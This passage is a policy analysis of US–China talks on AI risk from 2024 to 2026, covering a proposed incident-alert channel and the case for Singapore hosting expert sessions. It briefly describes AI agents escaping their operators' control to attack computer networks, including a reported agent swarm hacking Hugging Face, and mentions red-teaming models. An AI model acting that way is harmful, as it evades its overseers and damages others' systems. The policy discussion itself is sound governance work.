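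*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, calls the results of the talks "modest".

### Lima, November 2024

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met during the APEC summit in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment on its own in 2022. In May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China to match it. RSIS recommended it as the next subject for the two governments.

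The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the Lima statement. The dialogue did come first, but the Americans had been publicly asking for such a commitment anyway, so it is hard to say how much the one-day meeting added. Before the agreements of September 2026, Asia Society called the statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

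It is also narrow, covering only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. A military could still use AI to detect an attack or pass on orders. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun would rather have the two governments agree on "red lines" for its use there, and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

### Beijing, May 2026

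The two governments did not formally discuss the risks of AI again for about 18 months. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that the Trump administration changed its mind because of Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic that alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, the two sides quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

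After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish a dialogue between their governments. It did not say what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Bessent named talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

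Chinese experts had a longer list of proposals. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and suggested exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also wanted incident reporting and early warning, but only if they were reciprocal. Cai wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. These were personal views, but they show that an incident channel had support in China months before Washington formally proposed one.

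Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to begin. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reported in July that the participants, agenda and location were undecided, and that Beijing was still working out which ministries to send. One of its sources said that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. If the source was right, that would reverse the Geneva mismatch.

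Analysts in the same report said Beijing's main concerns were Mythos, how the United States would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict Chinese models that anyone can download. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side also doubted that the United States regulated its most advanced models well enough. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of training their models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation "groundless", and the talks went ahead 12 days later.

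### New York, September 2026

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York for the eighth round of their trade talks, four days before Xi was due at the White House. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a short report, mostly about trade, that mentions only in its last sentence that the teams discussed AI.

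China's commerce ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That wording makes AI part of the trade talks. Security officials and diplomats had led the talks in Geneva, whereas two economic officials who were also negotiating over tariffs led those in New York.

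This arrangement spared Bessent and He from having to build a new channel, because they had been meeting since May 2025 and both reported directly to their presidents. But it also ties the AI dialogue to the trade relationship. If the trade talks break down, the officials responsible for AI may stop meeting as well.

Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two sides now had a dialogue and might meet again in about two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, considered the meeting a success because both sides had committed to continuing the dialogue.

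### Washington and the incident channel

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI must always be "under human control". Trump had written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed new limits. They still agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Both could easily accept it because it does not require any company to slow down or change a product.

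The White House published the terms late the following evening. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists three:

- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November
- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"
- an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI

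China does not seem to have taken the third point very seriously. In Xinhua's report on the next summit, in November, Trump talks about "super intelligence" and Xi about "artificial intelligence".

The channel is a notification mechanism, an agreed way for one government to tell the other quickly about a dangerous incident. If an AI agent developed in one country escaped its operators' control and attacked computer networks in the other, the government under attack might conclude that its rival had ordered the attack. An early message could explain what had happened and what the sender was doing to stop it. Sun told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only that they recognise shared weaknesses.

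Sun also said the channel would need designated points of contact, a scheme for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. By mid-November the two governments had not published any of these. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The threshold for sending an alert is just as vague. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, while the White House text refers only to "SI incidents". In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent referred to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These three descriptions could mean quite different things. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for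 sharing AI models. The hack was serious, but it is not obvious that it threatened China's national security or that Washington would have had to report it.

The Hugging Face case also illustrates a problem that Manoj Harjani of RSIS raised with Lim and Kok: private companies have no role. Companies build and run most of the systems that could cause an incident, so a government can only warn its rival about what companies tell it or what it discovers itself. Neither government has said whether companies would have to report incidents for this purpose.

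A further difficulty is that a government that honestly reports an accident reveals to a competitor which of its own systems failed and perhaps what they can do. Shared vulnerability is a good reason to set up a channel, as Sun argues, but it may not be enough to make an official use it when an accident happens. Harjani thought the mechanism was "easily within reach" for both countries but doubted whether they would use it effectively.

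### How earlier hotlines performed

Some American commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Lim and Kok describe the overall record of direct lines between Washington and Beijing as "patchy". They recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

China has also closed channels on purpose to express displeasure, as it did with American commanders after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and with Taipei in 2016. This made the channels least reliable when relations were worst.

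An AI channel could fare better if the two governments kept it technical and used it often, as Taiwan and the mainland have done with certificate checks. But an emergency line would not be used regularly. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, told ThePrint that the two sides could also share observations and monitor safety incidents together. That would keep the line in use between emergencies but require much more openness than an occasional warning. In his November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be a small step in this direction.

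### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. A month earlier, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one of the results, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

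China's written account, which Xinhua published on the day of the meeting, does not mention such an agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces that account, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about the security risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it is not limited to the military, but weaker because Xinhua presents it as Xi's opinion about what the two sides should do. The only joint decision in the account is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, without specifying whether the plan will cover AI.

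| Subject | Who said it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | White House, September | Written, in an American fact sheet |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi, in Xinhua's report | Written, as Xi's view of what both countries should do |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, on CNBC | Oral, reported by one side |

The two accounts are compatible, since Xi might well have agreed with Trump in conversation and left it out of the published version. But Bessent has described the rule inconsistently, at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". Under the narrower version, a commander could approve an attack and then let an AI system choose the targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained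 how the rule would work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a second understanding, on basic safety rules. It does not say what the rules would be, and Xinhua's account mentions no such understanding.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi joined Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in issuing a written "Declaration toward Peace." The three governments declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts as the other main subjects. The declaration would have been an obvious place to extend the Lima statement to Russia, as Sun had suggested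 in May, but neither report mentions that the leaders did so.

The dispute over chips, which had troubled the Geneva talks, continued. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. China evidently did not see the new restrictions as a reason to stop talking, since it went ahead with the summit.

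### After Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the two countries have held a second round of their AI dialogue. The White House had promised a meeting by November, and Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that it would advance the dialogue. There was no mention of a separate session in Xinhua's report or in the remarks by Bessent that AsiaOne carried. By 5 December neither government appeared to have named a delegation, published an agenda or announced that the incident channel was working. The leaders may have counted their own conversation as the second round, in which case the experts have not yet held one.

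The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). One of the summit's three themes includes "super intelligence", according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). But Trump and Xi also left tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce for this meeting, so AI will have to share time with trade. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported as early as July that American officials were cutting back the G20's agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

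### Their own cities

All four of the 2026 contacts took place in China or the United States, and each was attached to a state visit, a round of trade talks or an APEC summit. AI played a small part in the September contact. The White House's list of results also covers tolls on international waterways and Iran's nuclear programme, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

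Meeting in their own cities did not put either government at an obvious disadvantage, because they took turns hosting. Xi hosted Trump in Beijing and Shenzhen, and Trump hosted Xi in Washington and expects to host him in Florida. Leaders who visit each other regularly need neutral ground less than Xi and Ma did in 2015 or Trump and Kim did in 2018.

The first session of the dialogue seems to have been held in New York because of the trade talks. Bessent and He had met in Paris in March, and if they had gone to another third country in September, the AI dialogue would probably have opened there. The location was still undecided in July, so a third country was at least possible, but no list of candidates is public.

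No American, Chinese or Singaporean official appears to have publicly proposed holding these talks in Singapore. When RSIS, which is based in Singapore, discussed in 2024 what the country could contribute after Geneva, it recommended helping Southeast Asian countries agree on limits for military AI and did not suggest hosting the talks.

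## Arguments for and against holding US–China AI talks in Singapore

The Xi–Ma and Trump–Kim meetings each needed a third country for reasons that do not apply between the United States and China. In 2015 Xi could not receive Ma in Beijing or visit him in Taipei without implying a position on Taiwan's political status. In 2018 Trump's advisers did not want him to travel to North Korea, because the visit itself would have been a reward for Kim. The United States and China have had diplomatic relations since 1979. Their presidents met three times in 2026, each time in one of the two countries, and did not need a special form of address.

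The main argument against Singapore is that the two governments do not need a third country to host their AI talks, and by meeting there they would lose the advantages of hosting. A leader who hosts gets the publicity of receiving the other, and officials who meet at home can consult their ministers in person. The time difference would also put the American delegates at a disadvantage. In winter, Singapore is 13 hours ahead of Washington and on the same time as Beijing, so Americans who needed new instructions at five in the afternoon would be asking for them at four in the morning Washington time. Geneva would divide the inconvenience more evenly, since in winter it is six hours ahead of Washington and seven behind Beijing.

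The argument is much weaker below the level of leaders, because officials from governments that recognise each other also meet in third countries. The United States and the Soviet Union had recognised each other since 1933, yet they negotiated their first agreements to limit nuclear arsenals mostly in Helsinki and Vienna. American and Chinese security and trade officials held 12 rounds of talks in third countries between 2021 and early 2026.

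Company staff may also prefer to meet in Singapore. In September 2026, American agencies accused Alibaba and other Chinese firms of copying from American models, so an Alibaba engineer might well prefer a meeting in Singapore to one in San Francisco. Alibaba had already sent people to the researchers' meeting in Singapore that May.

### After a rupture

A third country may be most useful when relations are too bad for visits. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now does research on AI governance, lists the dialogues that political crises have ended. After Nancy Pelosi went to Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

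Relations began to recover that May when Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Vienna, where neither had to be seen visiting the other's capital. Yet three weeks later China's defence minister refused formal talks with Austin in Singapore. Both cities were available, but Beijing wanted only the Vienna talks.

An AI dialogue could break down in the same way. RSIS warned in 2024 that nobody can fully separate AI talks from the general state of relations. If either country blamed the other for a serious AI incident, hosting the other's officials might look weak, and a week of quiet talks in a third country would be easier to defend. But a neutral city would not help if a tariff dispute stopped the trade officials who run the dialogue from meeting at all.

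### A long series: Helsinki and Vienna

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969 to 1972 (SALT I) show what hosting a series of expert sessions involves. Moscow preferred Helsinki and Washington preferred Vienna, so the delegations alternated between the two cities.

| Session | City | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helsinki | 17 November – 22 December 1969 | 5 weeks |
| 2 | Vienna | 16 April – 14 August 1970 | 17 weeks |
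| 3 | Helsinki | 2 November – 18 December 1970 | 7 weeks |
| 4 | Vienna | 15 March – 28 May 1971 | 11 weeks |
| 5 | Helsinki | 8 July – 24 September 1971 | 11 weeks |
| 6 | Vienna | 15 November 1971 – 4 February 1972 | 12 weeks |
| 7 | Helsinki | 28 March – 26 May 1972 | 8 weeks |

The delegations spent about 70 weeks in the two cities over two and a half years. Their hosts had to accommodate them for months at a time, protect them and avoid interfering. Most meetings alternated between the American and Soviet embassies, so Finland and Austria did not have to provide a room for them. Talks in Singapore could likewise alternate between the American and Chinese embassies there.

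Neither Finland nor Austria was equally close to both superpowers. A 1948 treaty with Moscow obliged Finland to resist any attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory by Germany or its allies. Austria was neutral but had a Western political and economic system. Alternating between the two countries made these differences matter less. If Beijing thought Singapore too close to Washington, the two governments could alternate between Singapore and another city.

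The American and Soviet delegations did most of the drafting, but much of the credit went elsewhere, and their hosts saw none of the ceremony that made Singapore famous in 2018. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately worked out a compromise in Washington on how to link limits on defensive and offensive missiles. The two governments announced it on 20 May 1971, while the delegations were meeting in Vienna. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the main agreements in Moscow a year later.

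The product of SALT I most relevant to AI is a smaller agreement, signed in Washington on 30 September 1971. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk nuclear war. Technical groups within the SALT delegations worked out the agreement while the main negotiations were still stuck on missiles. This is fairly good evidence that regular expert meetings can produce a notification mechanism before the two sides reach a broader agreement.

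The record is weaker evidence for a fixed venue in Asia, because American and Chinese negotiators chose a new city for each of their 12 rounds of security and trade talks. The ambassadors who met in Geneva and Warsaw from 1955 to 1970 kept the same venue for years, but the two countries had no embassies in each other's capitals then.

### A wider treaty conference

Balakrishnan suggested a framework convention on AI at the UN in September 2026. Garekar explains that such a convention could set out basic principles and create institutions, leaving details for later, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested a body to set common technical standards, and cited as models the agencies that oversee telecommunications and the peaceful use of nuclear technology.

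A conference of more than a hundred states needs a host and a chair, and Singaporeans have experience as both. Tommy Koh presided over the last stage of the UN conference on the law of the sea in 1981 and 1982, and Rena Lee chaired the negotiations that led to the 2023 treaty on the high seas. In August 2019, Singapore hosted the signing of a UN convention on commercial mediation by 46 states, including the United States and China. That is the closest Singapore has come to hosting a treaty that both countries signed, although the subject was uncontroversial and the convention was drafted at UN meetings in Vienna and New York.

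Singapore would be less neutral at an AI treaty conference than it was between Trump and Kim. According to Garekar, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding government oversight of the most advanced models. It has therefore taken a position on a question the conference would have to settle. A chair can hold views and still be fair, as Koh was widely thought to be, but chairing a conference is a different role from providing the "tea and coffee" in 2018.

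The United States and China also show little demand for a treaty. Balakrishnan said it was "too late to call for a halt", partly because of the rivalry between the superpowers. Kimmel thinks treaties between them are unlikely in the near term. The prospect of a treaty conference is therefore a good argument that Singapore could be useful later, rather than now.

### Would Washington accept Singapore?

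Washington had mixed views of Singapore in late 2026. In mid-November the US Commerce Department put Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk that AI chips would end up in China. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to those countries. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that American and Singaporean agencies were also looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing firm, on suspicion of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

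Two weeks after the listing, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation, still said that Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard" for trusted data centres. He was trying to reassure the region about its supply of chips, so his praise was partly meant to persuade. But Washington would be unlikely to hold Singapore up as a model if it considered the country a general security risk. The American complaint is about companies that buy chips, which has little bearing on whether American officials could safely meet there.

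Singapore also belongs to the American camp in one formal sense. It attended the first summit of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains for AI and semiconductors, in Washington on 12 December 2025. Its digital ministry said the United States had invited it (MDDI 2025). A month later, the ministry told Parliament that the summit's declaration was non-binding and that the other governments present included Japan, South Korea, Israel and Britain (MDDI 2026). Singapore has also signed a US-drafted political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, as RSIS notes.

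### Would Beijing?

Beijing has more obvious reasons for doubt, because Singapore is now one of the places where Washington enforces its chip restrictions. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said his government can help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. A Chinese negotiator might see that as helping the United States on China's main grievance.

Chinese leaders did not treat it that way in public. On 20 November 2026, days after the new chip rules, Xi met Wong in Shenzhen. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang then travelled to Singapore and said on 22 November that China was willing to deepen cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier says China ready to strengthen AI, green development cooperation* (2026). Such statements are routine at these meetings and do not address hosting, but Beijing could have shown displeasure and chose not to.

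China has repeatedly sent its negotiators to NATO countries, so it is unlikely to reject Singapore over a non-binding declaration on supply chains.

In Beijing on 21 November, Wong said that Singapore wanted to remain a place where both American and Chinese technologies could be tested and used (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). He gave the example of self-driving cars. Two Chinese companies already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes the same pattern among AI companies.

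For a meeting of experts, Singapore's work comparing AI governance frameworks may matter more than its record of hosting summits. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have compared their frameworks point by point, so that companies can see where the requirements overlap. Singapore has done the same with the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Its officials have therefore had to work out which terms on each side mean the same thing.

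### The choice about WAICO

The decision most likely to upset this balance is whether Singapore joins the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up. The founders include Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Singapore was not among them. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament on 9 September that Singapore had received an invitation and would weigh it alongside its other engagements (MDDI, 2026). Singapore does not appear to have announced a decision.

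In August, Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps on AI, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the message as a draft letter to the 35 countries that had signed up to Pax Silica or a related American statement on AI. Singapore and the Philippines are the only Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica, while five of Singapore's neighbours helped to found WAICO. Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups as of September, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026).

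Analysts quoted in that report disagree about whether Singapore should join. Some warn that joining could bring American technology sanctions. Chong Ja Ian thinks membership might give Singapore more influence over AI standards if WAICO proves substantive and independent. Staying out is probably safer for Singapore's chances of hosting talks, because Beijing has continued to offer it cooperation outside WAICO, while Washington has threatened consequences for countries that join. But publicly declining the invitation could offend China, so Singapore may prefer to leave it unanswered for as long as it can.

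Teo avoided the comparison, telling Parliament that it was "less meaningful" to compare individual initiatives. She said Singapore has a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China. These dialogues are useful for hosting talks because Singapore's officials already know the people on each side who would plan a session.

On this evidence, both governments would probably accept Singapore for a meeting of experts if they wanted to meet in a third country. Neither has said so, and the opportunity may not last. Singapore will chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2027, which Wong said would bring "many opportunities" to build bridges. The chair hosts the association's summits, which American and Chinese leaders or ministers usually attend, so an AI session could be added to one without anyone having to announce that they had chosen a neutral city.

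### What specialists advise

Most American specialists who have written about the AI dialogue want it to be small. Brookings argues that experts from the relevant agencies should meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. They should not negotiate concessions, and should leave export controls to other forums. They would start with three risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure.

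In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes starting the talks with testing for extreme risks. The two sides could discuss how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave before its release. They should not reveal the prompts they use to draw out sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge they feed into models. Singer also wants AI companies to advise the American government on what it can safely discuss.

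Others hope for more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted by Brookings, wants agreements that would place some limits on AI development in both countries. The analyst Paul Triolo, also quoted by Brookings, proposed a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. Brookings thought in July that Triolo's idea went beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. Two months later Trump and Xi agreed on part of it, an incident channel, but without the red lines.

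Kimmel surveyed seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China and six people who worked on unofficial dialogues about AI safety. They rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5, once for how much an official dialogue could achieve and once for how much the topic mattered. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave better than even odds of a productive dialogue to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

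The poll covered 13 people, all of them Kimmel's contacts or referrals, so it cannot settle which topics are feasible. The gap between the groups still matters because the pessimists are the ones who have sat opposite Chinese officials. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls and misuse by non-state actors ranked near the top. This result has some support on the Chinese side, where Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, names biological misuse as a danger from which neither country benefits.

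The host of talks between two governments has no control over the agenda, which the governments settle between themselves. Singapore could not stop a Chinese delegate from raising chip controls, as one did in Geneva in 2024. It did keep policy off the agenda at the 2025 meeting of AI researchers, but there it had invited private individuals and could decide what the meeting would cover.

Holding the talks in Singapore might slightly influence who comes. Brookings reports a rumour that Beijing was considering sending Cai Qi, one of the most powerful men in the Communist Party, which would have given the first session a political character. A week of technical work in Singapore, far from any summit, would be less attractive to a politician and easier to attend for engineers with offices nearby. But the 2024 Geneva talks were also a separate technical meeting in a neutral city, and the delegations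 still did not match.

A host can help most with regular sessions. It can reserve the same rooms every quarter, store equipment and documents between meetings, and quickly issue visas to specialists whom the delegations add at short notice. This makes the next session easier to hold, though either government can still cancel it.

### Does the location change the result?

The best-known experiments on this question come from *Location in negotiation* (2011), by the management researchers Graham Brown and Markus Baer. They gave some participants time to settle into an office and personalize it. These residents then bargained with visitors over the price of a wholesale coffee contract. Residents outperformed visitors by 60 to 160 percent, and people who bargained on neutral ground fell in between. Brown and Baer attribute part of the difference to confidence.

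If the experimental results apply to diplomacy, they favor a third country, since neutral ground gives neither side the advantage. Alternating between the two capitals, as Trump and Xi already do, would also even out the advantage over time. But the experiments differ greatly from diplomacy. Volunteers bargained once, over a single price, and every dollar one gained was a dollar the other lost. Diplomats work from instructions and can check with their capitals before accepting anything, which should make them less sensitive to whose office they are in.

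The kind of dialogue that Brookings and Singer recommend does not involve bargaining over a price. If two teams are comparing methods for testing models, it is not clear what a home advantage would be. A home advantage would matter more if the talks turned into the bargaining over limits that McGuire wants.

Real negotiations cannot easily show how the venue affects the outcome, because governments choose the venue themselves. They may go to a neutral city when relations are bad and visit each other when an agreement is close, which would make neutral cities look less effective than they are. SALT I comes closer to a fair comparison, since the same delegations worked on the same subject in Helsinki and Vienna. There was no obvious difference between the sessions in the two cities, and neither set produced the compromise of May 1971.

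### Five days on incident notification

If the two governments each sent a dozen experts to Singapore for five days to work out how their new incident channel should operate, the work might be divided as follows.

| Day | Task | What Singapore could supply | What only the two governments could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare past incidents and agree on terms | Rooms, interpreters, a bilingual glossary | An honest account of incidents on their own side |
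| 2 | Set the threshold for an alert | Invented test cases, if both sides asked | The threshold itself |
| 3 | Design the message and the procedure | Technicians and a mock-up on an isolated network | Named offices, staff on duty day and night, the real line |
| 4 | Rehearse an incident | Separate rooms, a script and a clock | The officials who would really send and receive alerts |
| 5 | Report to the capitals | Dates and rooms for the next session | Approval, and rules for what companies must report |

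The second day would be the hardest, because the experts would have to define an AI incident without a trigger as clear as the one in the 1971 nuclear agreement, the possible detonation of a weapon. They would need to describe an incident by its effects, such as an AI agent entering another country's computer networks when its operator cannot stop it. The definition should leave out intentions. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets "with the intent of" helping their own companies, and that the promise was unenforceable because neither trusted the other to judge intent.

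On the fourth day, the script could adapt the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, with the victim in China. The American team would have to decide when it knew enough to send a warning and how much to reveal about the model, and the Chinese team would have to decide whether to believe the warning. The organisers could measure how long the message took and where it was delayed. They might find, for instance, that the American official on duty had no one to call at the AI company.

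Writing that script would take Singapore beyond hosting, since whoever writes the test cases influences where the threshold is set. Wong's proposal for an incident reporting pilot adds to the difficulty, because Singapore might hope to receive the alerts as well. The two delegations could avoid this by bringing their own cases and using Singapore only for rooms, interpreters and equipment.

Even with the five days, each government would still have to write its own domestic rules on how quickly companies must report an incident to it and what happens to those that don't.
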